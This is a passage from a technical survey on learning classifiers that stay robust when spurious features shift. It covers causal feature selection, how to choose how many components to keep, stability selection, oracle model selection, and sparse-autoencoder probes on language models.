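The theorem needs a limited ambiguous range that applicants can leave. When outcomes are partly random everywhere, Góis and colleagues instead divide the classifier's cross-entropy loss after people have adapted into three parts:

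loss = lost information + transfer error + unavoidable randomness.

*Lost information* is the predictive information a classifier lacks because it doesn't observe the hidden factor. *Transfer error* is the extra error from using a rule learned before people adapted instead of the best rule for the changed population. A causal classifier has no transfer error, but it loses more information than a classifier that uses every feature, because it ignores clues to the hidden factor. That loss can't exceed the factor's entropy, which is at most 0.69 nats if the factor takes two values. The transfer error of a classifier that uses every feature has no upper limit.

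The same comparison applies to the example with X₁ and X₂. Dropping X₂ increases squared error by 0.5, while keeping it under least squares adds v²/4 in transfer error when X₂ shifts by v. Removing X₂ therefore helps once v²/4 exceeds 0.5. In the model used by Góis and colleagues, causal features have zero transfer error only because the hidden factor is independent of them and keeps its distribution. If the hidden factor shifts, as C₁ did above, a causal predictor has transfer error too.

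In simulations, Góis and colleagues searched for the best linear classifier at each level of effort that applicants were willing to make. As that level rose, the best weight on the non-causal feature fell gradually to zero. When applicants made more effort at test time than the bank had allowed for, only classifiers restricted to the causal feature stayed accurate. These results apply to loans, fraud and spam, where people may change their behaviour to get past a classifier. The case for removal is weaker in most image benchmarks, because non-causal features such as the background behind a bird are not chosen to fool the classifier.

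### Using unstable features with care

A classifier can also learn from a spurious feature without taking it as an input, which is an alternative to keeping the feature at its training weight or simply deleting it. Khani and Liang do this with *robust self-training*, in which a model with the spurious feature labels a large set of unlabelled examples, and a model without the feature then trains on both the original labels and the new ones. In the opening example, the second model learns the weights [2, a] directly, so it makes the same predictions as the first, but changing s no longer affects them.

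On CelebA, this gave an average accuracy of 83.2 per cent, close to the 83.5 per cent of the model with the earrings input. Accuracy in the earrings-only group was 58.7 per cent, close to the 59.1 per cent from plain removal. Top-K selection could use the same method, with the baseline labelling extra images to train the reduced classifier. But the reduced classifier would also learn the baseline's mistakes, which is harmful in cases like a = −1.

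Another option is to relearn how the unstable feature relates to the label in each new domain. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) shows how to do this without labels from that domain. Its method, Stable Feature Boosting, first trains a classifier on stable features. In the new domain, this classifier's predictions serve as provisional labels, and a second classifier learns to predict them from the unstable features.

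The provisional labels contain errors, but one can correct for them. Let e₀ and e₁ be the shares of correct provisional labels in classes 0 and 1. If the stable and unstable features are independent given the true label, then

P(true label 1 | unstable) = [P(provisional label 1 | unstable) + e₀ − 1] / (e₀ + e₁ − 1).

Suppose the provisional labels are right 75 per cent of the time in both classes, and the unstable feature has reversed and now matches the true label only 10 per cent of the time. Among examples where the feature indicates class 1, 30 per cent have a provisional label of 1. The formula gives (0.30 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.10, which is correct. The combined classifier can treat the feature as evidence for the opposite class and reach 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for the stable feature alone. The stable features only need to be slightly better than chance, but weaker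 ones require more unlabelled data.

In a simulation with these accuracies, ERM scored 9.9 per cent, IRM 74.9 and Stable Feature Boosting 89.2. Stable Feature Boosting also worked in a second simulation that violated the independence condition. On PACS, adapting the unstable features added 2 to 3 points in each test domain. On a medical imaging dataset, all the methods performed about equally well after proper tuning. Chen and colleagues' method for graphs uses the same kind of provisional labels to adapt the varying features.

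Zuo and Wang decide separately for each domain which features to keep. They fit one predictor for each candidate set of features on the pooled training data. A second model learns to pick a predictor from unlabelled summaries of a domain, such as the variance of X and its correlation with C₂. In the example above, a jump in the variance of X without a matching jump in C₂ is a sign that X has become unreliable. The method beat fixed feature sets in simulations and two applications, although the gain on census income was small. It needs training domains in which the unreliable feature has already failed. Zuo and Wang also prove that no summary is enough if a harmless shift and a harmful one have the same effect on the unlabelled data.

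Both of these methods require unlabelled data from the new domain, which Cheng and Li do not use. Without such data, one can still use causal knowledge to favour some features without excluding the rest. *CAFE* (2026) does this when building new features for tabular data. When census data shifted between states or years, it kept 91.4 to 95.2 per cent of its original performance. A competing method that built features from correlations did worse than the unprocessed features in two of the three shifts. The comparison concerns newly built features, so it does not contradict Nastl and Hardt's finding that the original features are worth keeping.

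## How many components should be kept, and what do selection mistakes cost?

Selection discards components that the classifier needs if K is too small, and keeps useless components, perhaps including a shortcut, if K is too large. Wan and colleagues provide the best measurements of the harm from these mistakes, although they used simulated tabular data instead of latent components.

Wan and colleagues built SCM3K, a benchmark of 3,450 regression tasks, each with 40 to 1,000 features and 1,000 samples. A random causal graph generates each task, so they know the target's true Markov boundary, the smallest set of features that makes the rest uninformative about the target. They trained six kinds of model on all the features, then on the boundary features alone, and compared their test errors.

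### The gain from a perfect selection

| Model | Median reduction in error (%) |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 35 |
| Neural network | 24 |
| TabICL | 18 |
| TabPFN | 12 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 4 |
| Lasso | 2 |

TabPFN and TabICL are transformers pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. They take in a whole new table at once and make predictions without further training.

The gain depends on how much selection a model already does. Lasso sets many weights to zero and boosted trees split only on features that help, so both already leave out most useless features. Ridge regression gives every feature some weight, so it benefits most from having fewer features. Top-K selection should therefore help less when the final classifier has an ℓ1 penalty.

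The gain was small in tables with fewer than 200 features and largest in wide tables where most features were redundant. The share of redundant features and the choice of model each explained about 22 per cent of the variation in the gain. The type of equation linking the variables explained about 1 per cent.

### When the boundary has to be estimated

The boundary is unknown in real data, so Wan and colleagues tested three algorithms that estimate it. GES searches for the causal graph that best fits the data, while Grow-Shrink and HITON-MB test for conditional independence around the target. In the table, *precision* is the share of selected features that belong to the boundary, and *recall* is the share of the boundary that the algorithm found. The last three columns give the percentage of tasks in which the selected features outperformed the full set.

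| Features | Algorithm | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Ridge wins | TabPFN wins | XGBoost wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | GES | 82.6 | 33.0 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 13.6 |
| 40 | Grow-Shrink | 84.4 | 69.1 | 48.6 | 20.7 | 48.6 |
| 40 | HITON-MB | 76.4 | 43.2 | 10.5 | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| 200 | Grow-Shrink | 57.0 | 75.2 | 98.9 | 37.4 | 77.9 |
| 200 | HITON-MB | 81.8 | 48.5 | 58.0 | 1.1 | 55.8 |

GES finished only 9.4 per cent of the tasks with 80 features and none with 100. The other two algorithms reached 200 features within the computing budget, but the true boundary helps most in tables with more than 200 features.

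At 200 features, Grow-Shrink and HITON-MB have similar F1 scores (0.63 and 0.59), which combine precision and recall, but their predictive value is very different. Grow-Shrink finds more of the boundary but also includes many more irrelevant features, and it wins more often with all three models. Even so, TabPFN usually does better with the full table.

### Missing features cost more than redundant ones

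Wan and colleagues then changed the set of true features directly, either removing some or adding features from outside it. Removing a feature did more harm than adding one in every case they report. The difference was especially large for lasso, because an extra feature did it almost no harm. For ridge regression, the difference shrank as the tables gained columns.

A redundant feature costs only estimation variance, which shrinks with more data, while the error from a missing feature does not.

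Suppose a least-squares model has 20 useful features and the noise variance is 1. One of these features has variance 1 and a weight of 0.3, and is independent of the rest. Dropping it adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the expected squared error, however large the sample. Keeping useless features would add the same error if there were about 80 of them with 1,000 examples, or about 820 with 10,000.

Dropping a feature does less harm when a remaining feature is closely correlated with it. If the correlation is 0.9, dropping the feature adds only 0.09 × (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.017 to the error, about as much as adding 16 useless features with a sample of 1,000.

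Wan and colleagues fitted a simple model that uses the numbers of correct and incorrect features to predict the gain from selection. For TabPFN, the selection was likely to beat the full table only when recall exceeded roughly 0.8. None of the three algorithms averaged a recall that high at any table size. The threshold is approximate because the fitted model treats all members of the boundary as equally important.

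When Wan and colleagues kept only the target's direct causes and effects, leaving out the other causes of those effects, ridge regression did worse than with the full boundary at every table size, and TabPFN did worse on tables with 200 to 800 features. These other causes can help predict the target even if they have no connection with it. For example, if a drug causes the same symptom as a disease, knowing whether a patient takes the drug helps a doctor interpret the symptom. A latent component that plays the drug's role would look insufficient when tested alone, so a score that rewards sufficiency could rank it too low.

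### A larger K is safer, unless the extra component is a shortcut

These results suggest choosing a larger K when in doubt. Any set that contains the whole boundary allows the best possible prediction, given enough data. The case for a larger K is weaker when the final classifier handles redundant inputs badly, as ridge regression does.

This applies to latent components only by analogy. SCM3K consists of simulated regression tasks with observed variables, and the same causal graph generates the training and test data. Redundant components probably add even less error in image classification, which has many more examples. In a least-squares model with 60,000 examples, an extra segment of 16 numbers increases the error by only about 0.0003 times the noise variance. Overfitting is therefore a poor reason to delete a segment, and the main reason must be that the segment may carry a shortcut.

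A shortcut can reverse the asymmetry. In the earlier example, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, both variables belong to the Markov boundary. But keeping X₂ leads to large errors if it shifts a long way in a new domain, and more training data from the old domains would not reduce them.

*Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019) handles this by splitting the boundary into predictors whose relationship with the target is stable across environments and those whose relationship varies. It proves that, under mild conditions, an optimal set of predictors for generalising across environments exists, called the *stable blanket*. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) extends the idea to systems with unobserved variables and feedback. The full boundary is best for a single environment, while the stable blanket is best when the predictor has to work in unseen ones.

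A larger K is the safer choice only if the extra components have a stable relationship with the label. The causal score measures how the baseline uses a component, so stability needs a separate check, which can cover only the training domains.

### Why the test domain cannot be used to set K

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that choosing a method's settings is part of the learning problem, so a method is incomplete until it specifies how to choose them without the test domain. The easiest way to set K is to try several values and report the one with the highest accuracy on the test domain. The paper calls this *oracle* selection and does not accept it as a valid benchmark.

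A value of K can score best partly by luck. Suppose eight values of K are equally good, but their measured accuracies vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the eight will look about 2.8 points better than it is, on average. Variation of this size is realistic. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, retrained image classifiers with different random seeds and found median standard deviations of 2.3 and 1.2 points on two benchmarks. Cheng and Li's printed averages for Top-2, Top-3 and Top-4 on the digits differ by at most 0.5 points (about 1.2 if recalculated from the four test domains), so Top-3 may have come first by chance.

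*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that, across 2,047 datasets, picking the best of ten models by test performance gave an AUC 0.040 higher than picking one at random. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Some of that difference is real, since the selected model is often better than a random one.

The more serious problem is that choosing K by test accuracy uses the test labels to identify which components are shortcuts. Suppose the score ranks the bill first, the plumage second and the water third, and the test domain shows birds on the wrong backgrounds. Accuracy rises up to K = 2 and falls at K = 3. Anyone who picks K = 2 from this curve has used the test labels to find out that the water is a shortcut. The result shows that the ranking contains a good subset, but not that the procedure would find that subset for a domain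 without labels, which is what a test on an unseen domain is supposed to show.

Oracle selection can change which method appears better. The table below gives Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's accuracies (%) on coloured digits, where the link between colour and label differs between domains.

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Validation images from the training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 |
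| Held-out training domains | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 |

IRM has a large advantage only when its settings are chosen using the test domain. No method beat ERM's average across the seven datasets by more than one point when the settings for both were chosen the same way.

On the digits, all three values of K that Cheng and Li report beat ERM by a wide margin, so tuning K among them cannot explain the gain.

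Papers still differ in how they use the test domain for model selection. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) selects its models on the test domain. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data, reports oracle results as a supplement but does not treat them as valid for benchmarking. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends using several test domains, because it is harder to fit one choice of settings to all of them than to a single domain.

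### Choosing K with the training domains

Validation images from the training domains are poorly suited to choosing K. A shortcut works in those domains, so removing it lowers validation accuracy. On Cheng and Li's digits, ERM was about 2 points more accurate on the training domains than the reduced classifiers. If the ERM classifier used all the segments of the same encoder, choosing K this way would have meant keeping every segment and losing the whole gain on unseen domains.

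*Leave-one-domain-out* validation is closer to the real task. For Top-K selection it would work as follows:

1. Set one training domain aside.
2. Train the baseline on the other domains, then score and rank the components.
3. Train a reduced classifier for each value of K and measure its accuracy on the domain set aside.
4. Repeat this for every training domain, and choose the K with the highest average accuracy.
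5. Run the whole procedure again on all the training domains with that K.

Scoring has to happen inside the loop, because otherwise the held-out domain influences the ranking. An encoder trained on the source images has to be trained inside the loop for the same reason. With four domains and eight segments, the loop requires four baselines and 32 small classifiers, which takes little compute if the encoder is frozen.

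The method needs enough domains. Cheng and Li train on only two domains in PACS, so setting one aside leaves a single domain for scoring, and a worst case over one domain cannot reveal an unstable component. They train on four domains of digits, but all four show light strokes on a dark background, so no split would expose a component that fails on inverted digits.

Leave-one-domain-out validation has a mixed record for choosing other settings. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments, ERM's average accuracy was 63.8 per cent with this method and 67.0 per cent with ordinary validation images. Most of the difference came from the coloured digits. On the other six datasets, the gap was about 0.8 points.

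Zaveri developed a combined rule on two image benchmarks and tested it, unchanged, on two others. The rule takes the 16 best of 64 configurations by ordinary validation, then picks the one with the highest leave-one-domain-out accuracy after subtracting the standard deviation across domains. Compared with ordinary validation alone, it raised accuracy by 0.10 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.69 to +0.96. It did better on five test domains and worse on nine.

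Zaveri suggests several possible reasons. The differences among the training domains may not resemble the shift to the test domain, and each validation model trains on one fewer domain than the final model. The accuracies are also noisy, so the top configuration may have scored highest by chance. However, the study tuned settings such as the learning rate and dropout, whereas K determines which information the classifier receives. Domains held out of training may therefore be more useful for choosing K than for tuning those settings, but none of these studies tests this.

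Better selection could matter a lot. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compared the model saved at the best validation accuracy with the model from the same training run that performed best on the test domain. With three generalisation techniques combined, the validation-selected model achieved only 53 per cent of the best test-domain model's gain in one setting and 26 per cent in another. These percentages probably understate how well validation selection works, because the best test-domain model's gain is partly due to luck.

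No rule for choosing K that uses only the training domains can always succeed. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for model checkpoints, and the argument also covers K. Suppose the classifiers for K = 3 and K = 4 disagree about some input. One possible test domain contains only that input, labelled as the first classifier predicts, and another contains only that input, labelled as the second predicts. The training data are the same in both cases, so the rule chooses the same K, and the resulting classifier is wrong in at least one of them. Any guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how the test domain may differ from the training domains.

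Liu and colleagues keep every saved model within 0.5 points of the best validation accuracy, then choose the one whose predicted probabilities are most reliable. A similar rule for Top-K selection would take the smallest K whose accuracy is within some tolerance of the best. On Cheng and Li's digits, a tolerance of 0.5 points would reject all three reduced classifiers, while a tolerance of 2 points would select Top-3. But choosing the 2-point tolerance after seeing the test results would again be oracle selection.

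### A score threshold

A threshold on the score lets the number of components vary with the data. The natural reference point is the score of a component that the baseline ignores. Overwriting it changes nothing, so its worst NC is the baseline's accuracy a in the training domain where the baseline does best. Keeping it alone gives a random guess, so with C equally common classes its SF is 1 − 1/C. Without the stability term, its score is therefore

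−a − 1 + 1/C.

With ten classes and an accuracy of 98 per cent, this is −1.88, while a component that fully determines the label scores −0.1. One could keep every component whose score exceeds −1.88 by more than the sampling error.

Redundancy is a greater danger with a threshold than with a fixed K. In the earlier majority-vote example, three copies of the cause all scored the same as noise. Top-K selection might still keep one of them by chance, but a threshold would discard all three.

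Godon and colleagues use a statistical test to decide when to stop adding rules to their list. After adding each rule, they test whether the labels still depend on the environment among the examples that the list has not yet ruled out. They stop if the test finds no dependence at the 5 per cent level. One could similarly add components in order of score until the label no longer depends on the domain, given the reduced classifier's prediction. But with a small sample, the test may miss a real dependence, and the procedure would then stop too early and leave out causes.

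### Stability under resampling

If a small change in the training sample changes the selection, the chosen set is partly accidental. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) turns this idea into a general method that repeats the selection on many random subsamples, usually half the data each, and keeps the features selected in at least a fraction τ of them.

The method comes with a bound on mistakes. If each run selects q of p candidates on average, the expected number V of falsely selected features satisfies

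E(V) ≤ q² / [(2τ − 1) · p].

*Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) explains that the bound essentially assumes every noise feature is equally likely to be selected, and gives 0.6 to 0.9 as the usual range for τ. At τ = 0.9, the bound is about 0.6 false selections for 16 of 512 coordinates and 1.1 for 3 of 10 segments, which is a weak guarantee for a set of three. At τ = 0.6, the bound for 5 of 10 segments is 12.5, more than the number of segments. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a tool for analysing DNA sequences, warns its users when this happens.

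*Variable selection with error control* (2011) uses pairs of non-overlapping half-samples and does not need the assumption about noise features. It bounds both the number of selected features that had a low probability of selection and the number of excluded features that had a high one. The second bound comes closer to addressing the more harmful mistake, dropping a useful feature, but it does not cover useful features that the underlying method rarely selects.

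Correlated features often fall into that category. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) notes that near-equivalent features easily replace each other between runs. If two copies of a cause are each selected half the time, neither reaches the tool's default threshold of 0.7, and the final set contains neither copy. SeqMaestro also counts clusters of similar features, treating a cluster as selected whenever any member is.

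*A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes* (2026) compared the stability of feature selection across values of K when predicting opioid use disorder. It measured stability by *Jaccard similarity*, the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. For one method based on boosted trees, the average similarity was 0.765 for the top 100 codes and 0.786 for the top 300. At 0.765, two lists of 100 share about 87 codes.

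For small sets of components, these figures should be compared with chance. Two random choices of 3 segments out of 8 have an average similarity of 0.26. The average rises to 0.61 for 6 out of 8, and keeping all 8 always gives 1. Choosing the K with the highest similarity would therefore favour keeping everything.

Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi (2026), in *Causal Stability Selection*, adapt the method to finding patient characteristics that change the effect of a treatment. Nobody can observe an individual's treatment effect directly, so their version repeatedly estimates it with a model trained on one part of the data and selects characteristics on another part. They prove a bound on the expected number of false selections. In a simulation with 10 real effect modifiers among 100 characteristics, lasso was run on estimated effects, and more than 80 per cent of its selections were false.

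Component scores also depend on a fitted model, so it would make sense to train the baseline on one part of each subsample and score the components on the other. The theorem does not automatically apply to component scores, because it concerns treatment effects. It also limits false inclusions but not missed features, which did more harm in SCM3K.

Stable selection is weak evidence that a component isn't a shortcut. If the baseline relies on the water in every subsample, the water component will be selected every time. Resampling images measures sampling error, but finding a relationship that changes between domains requires comparing whole domains or leaving them out.

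### Penalties in place of a cut

A soft penalty removes the need to choose K. *Causal Regularization* (2017), which shares its title with Janzing's later paper, argues that noise or selection bias can push true causes below a hard cut-off. Its method keeps all the variables and adjusts the ℓ1 penalty on each one according to its causal score, so a cause with a mistakenly low score can still contribute if it predicts well enough.

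*CaberNet* (2025), a method for predicting the energy use of heating and cooling systems, learns the cut during training. Each feature has a gate with a value f between 0 and 1. An ℓ1 penalty pushes the gates towards zero, and a second penalty is proportional to

−f ln f − (1 − f) ln(1 − f),

which is largest at f = 0.5 and vanishes at 0 and 1. Together they push each feature towards being fully on or fully off, so the number of features is a result of training.

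These methods still require choosing a penalty strength, which raises the same problem as choosing K. *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality* (2021) applied separate penalties to causal and spurious features. Changing their strength barely affected accuracy on the ordinary test set. On counterfactual examples, a stronger penalty on spurious features raised performance and a stronger penalty on causal features lowered it. Ordinary validation data would therefore have given little guidance on how strong to make either penalty.

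## Does selecting internal features make text classifiers and language-model probes more robust?

Most of the evidence so far comes from images and tabular data. Language models provide another test, because researchers have built tools that split a model's internal activations into thousands of features. A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts something about a text from those activations, such as whether a headline made the front page. If selecting features makes predictors more robust, a probe that uses a few well-chosen features should predict more accurately on unfamiliar text than one that uses the whole activation vector.

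### Why sparse autoencoder latents look like good candidates

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes its long list of latents f from an activation vector x in one layer of the model:

f = σ(Wx + b),

where σ is a simple nonlinear function, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds x from fixed directions, one per latent:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + constant.

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of f, which makes the latents sparse.

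In principle, this removes several obstacles to Top-K selection. Some neurons in the skin-lesion network responded to both the lesion and the coloured patch, whereas each latent should represent a single concept. With tens of thousands of latents, or even a million, some are likely to match what the task needs. Researchers can also delete latent i from a running model by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from x and letting the computation continue.

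High probe accuracy is weak evidence that an SAE's latents match real concepts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic activations built from known features. For almost every SAE, probes on 16 latents detected single features with more than 99 per cent accuracy. Yet the average similarity between the latents and the true features, where 1 is a perfect match, ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin also cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that two training runs of the same SAE with different random seeds share only about 30 per cent of their latents.

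### No consistent advantage on 113 datasets

The largest test of selected latents is *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), who collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. They ran each text through the language model Gemma-2-9B and recorded the activations at the last token (a word or part of a word). For each latent, they calculated the difference between its mean activations on positive and negative training examples. They kept the k latents with the largest absolute differences and trained a logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty on those alone. They used k = 16 for probes that are easy to interpret and k = 128 for better accuracy.

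This score is purely correlational, so the results don't tell us how well a causal ranking would do.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods trained on the full activations, including logistic regression, boosted trees and a small neural network. For each task, they picked the method with the highest validation AUC and recorded its test AUC, once choosing from the ordinary methods alone and once with the SAE probes added. If the selected latents captured something the ordinary methods missed, adding the SAE probes should have raised the test AUC.

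It did not. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an SAE probe came first in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test AUC fell slightly. Nor was there a meaningful gain when the training set shrank to as few as two examples, or when positive examples made up from 5 to 95 per cent of the data. To test label noise, Kantamneni and colleagues flipped up to half of the training labels and compared a 128-latent probe directly with logistic regression. The latents again gave no advantage on average. Results were similar for a second language model, Llama-3.1-8B.

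The simplicity argument predicts the largest benefit when data is scarce, so the scarce-data result is evidence against it. One likely reason for the result is the penalty for choosing a small subset from a very large dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs with some components frozen at random values were competitive in the same kind of probing, because with tens of thousands of latents some will match a concept by chance. Using fewer latents also lowered accuracy, with AUC rising steadily with k on almost every dataset.

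Simpler predictors did help with one kind of labelling error. Three language models voted on 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and disagreed with 25 per cent of the official labels. On held-out sentences with a wrong official label, a single latent that responds to ungrammatical text was more accurate than a 128-latent probe, which was more accurate than logistic regression. The simpler predictors apparently learned fewer of the errors. But all three were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the single latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

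### Shifted text and the pruning test

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested the probes on eight datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts, and SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression. They changed the language in three datasets, altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in three others, and used existing, harder versions of grammar and logic tasks for the last two.

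One possible explanation was that the probes had selected spurious latents. To test this, Kantamneni and colleagues took the top eight latents for each of three tasks and used a language model to describe them. A second model, OpenAI's o1, then ranked the latents by relevance. The researchers instructed it to mark down latents that would be misleading under the particular shift, information that Cheng and Li's procedure does not have. They then trained probes on the top-ranked latent, the top two, and so on up to all eight.

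Pruning from eight latents to one raised AUC on the shifted data by 0.024 for detecting the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 for a question-answering task. For the third task, identifying politicians among historical figures, Kantamneni and colleagues write in the main text that AUC "increases" by 0.077 after pruning. It almost certainly fell by that amount, because they also conclude that this task needs all eight latents and report in the appendix that pruning failed on it.

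Even where pruning helped, it recovered only a small part of the performance lost to the shift. The "living room" task shows why. The top-ranked latent responds to mentions of living rooms in English but did not respond at all to the French translation, and its AUC fell from 0.99 on English text to 0.64 on the French test set. The latent that o1 ranked last, which supposedly represents laboratory equipment, did slightly better on the French text, at 0.65.

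A causal score would probably not have avoided this failure. In English, the "living room" latent is almost perfectly sufficient for a correct prediction, and a probe that relied on it would fail without it. The latent is also relevant to the task by any ordinary standard, but it is too narrow, and only a training domain in another language could have shown that.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies another failure that begins in the encoder, which occurs on new combinations of familiar concepts. In a small example with three concepts, the training data pair the first with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. Even SAEs trained with the true concept values failed to reconstruct the missing combination. Ordinary linear probes can also fail when there are more concepts than dimensions. Ranking the latents cannot restore information that the encoder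 has represented wrongly.

### Ranking latents by intervention

Ranking latents by class means can easily favour a shortcut. In one of the 113 datasets, which mixes human and AI-written texts, a latent that responds mainly to punctuation reached an AUC of 0.82. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space. Another latent separated news topics with an AUC of about 0.99, apparently by responding to text length.

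Interventions on a linear probe would not fix this. If the probe's score is w₁f₁ + … + wₘfₘ, replacing fᵢ with a value fᵢ′ from another text changes the score by

wᵢ(fᵢ′ − fᵢ).

One can calculate a latent's effect on the probe from the fitted weights and the data, without an experiment. If a probe has learned to use full stops, it gives the punctuation latent a large weight, and intervening on that latent confirms that it matters to the probe. An intervention provides new information only if one observes the language model's output, because the model processes the changed activation through its remaining layers.

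Guo, Li and Chen (2026) do this in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Let H be the activation, F(H) the model's output (here, the log-probability of an answer) and Δ(H) the change that the intervention makes. They rank latents by the estimated average effect

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)],

where the gradient ∇F shows how sensitive the output is to a small change in each direction. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network per prompt.

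A coordinate of H can predict the model's output without affecting it. Suppose that two coordinates are always equal and the model uses only the second. A probe on the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1, but changing that coordinate alone does not change the output.

Guo and colleagues prove more generally that observed texts reveal the model's behaviour only along the directions in which their activations differ. One could add a term to F that is zero for every observed activation but grows in some other direction. This would not change any of the correlations, class means or probe weights, but the effect of an intervention in that direction could take any value. In their tests, nearly all of a typical intervention lay outside the observed directions, partly because each group contained at most eleven prompts.

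The comparison of rankings covered four pairs of language models and SAEs. When deleting a single latent changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, while a linear probe did so in only 17 to 35 per cent. The probe's accuracy can fall below 50 per cent because a prediction of no change counts as wrong. Many of the latents were active only at earlier tokens, where a probe on the final token cannot detect them.

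The choice of latents changed too. Guo and colleagues selected up to ten per task and deleted them on new prompts. Deleting sets chosen by estimated effect changed the output more than deleting sets chosen by correlation or probe weight in every combination of model and task, and more than deleting sets chosen by class means, Kantamneni and colleagues' criterion, in most combinations. But this test favours ranking by estimated effect, because it measures the effect that ranking was designed to predict. It does not show that a classifier trained on those latents would be more accurate.

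*Decodability is Not Causality* by Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) shows that the latents most aligned with a probe can differ from those that most affect a model's answers. The team instructed a language model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, then ranked its latents by alignment with a probe for truth and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to each latent. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings. Deleting 16 latents that ranked highly on both changed 13 per cent of the answers, compared with 6 per cent for latents that ranked highly only on probe alignment and 1 per cent for random ones.

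In a sample of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "true" to "false". The model's accuracy under the deceptive instruction had been 40 per cent and did not improve. The latents on both lists clearly influenced the answers, but deleting them did not make the answers more truthful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs with frozen random components also did well on a test of causal editing, so successfully changing a model's output does not prove that the latents represent real concepts.

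### Deleting latents linked to a known shortcut

The best-known favourable result comes from a 2024 study by Marks and colleagues, who removed bias from a classifier by deleting latents that seemed irrelevant to its task. Kantamneni and colleagues list it among the few cases where SAEs had helped with a practical problem, and note that each of those studies examined only one example.

Researchers later turned the method into a benchmark called *spurious correlation removal*. *AdaptiveK* (2025) describes a typical version. A linear classifier learns to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, so it relies partly on gender. Researchers then delete the latents most strongly linked to gender and calculate

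score = (accuracy after deletion − biased accuracy) / (unbiased accuracy − biased accuracy).

The unbiased accuracy comes from a classifier trained directly on profession. If the biased classifier is 60 per cent accurate, the unbiased one is 90 per cent accurate, and deletion raises the biased one's accuracy to 66 per cent, the score is 0.2.

For a standard SAE, Chanin measured an average score of 0.17 after deleting 10 latents and 0.35 after deleting 500. Most of the lost accuracy did not return, even though the researchers knew what the shortcut was and had labels for it, which is not the case in Top-K selection. However, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) notes that the benchmark does not retrain the classifier after the deletion. Retraining might recover more of the accuracy, as it did for NeuronTune.

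The score is also an unreliable measure of how well an SAE separates concepts. In Chanin's synthetic tests, a perfect SAE, whose latents were the true features, scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents deleted, better SAEs tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Chanin recommends against using the benchmark. Its later results provide little support for the original example, though these problems don't invalidate that example.

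### Causal scoring in text classifiers

Zhou and Zhu tested their soft version of causal scoring on BERT, an older language model, using four datasets with known shortcuts, such as beer reviews in which comments about appearance tend to accompany low ratings. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The two comparison methods are AFR, the automatic feature reweighting described earlier, and JTT, which trains a second model with extra weight on the examples that the first gets wrong.

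| Dataset | ERM (%) | Better of JTT and AFR (%) | Zhou and Zhu (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 57.4 | 69.3 | 70.7 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 67.9 | 73.4 | 75.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 85.0 | 85.8 | 88.7 |
| Beer reviews | 90.0 | 92.0 | 93.0 |

The method combines causal scoring with a penalty on correlated features and a reweighting of the training examples. Zhou and Zhu also tested these parts separately and in combination on the Yelp reviews. Causal scoring alone raised worst-group accuracy from 85.0 to 85.8 per cent. The correlation penalty alone raised it to 86.6 per cent, and the penalty and causal scoring together raised it to 87.0. The penalty and reweighting together also gave 87.0 per cent, and all three parts gave 88.7.

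These gains are small, and each comes from a single training run. The printed accuracies are consistent with a worst group of 231 reviews. If that is its size, the rise from 86.6% to 87.0% is one more review classified correctly, and the rise from 87.0% to 88.7% is four more. The sign problem in the printed formula also makes it unclear what the causal term rewarded. The experiment gives clearer support for separating the features first than for scoring them causally.

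*UNMASK* intervenes on the text instead of the latents. It uses a language model to generate candidate surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. It keeps the patterns that statistical tests show to be predictive of a label in two separate parts of the training data. For example, in MultiNLI, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times higher when the word "never" appears.

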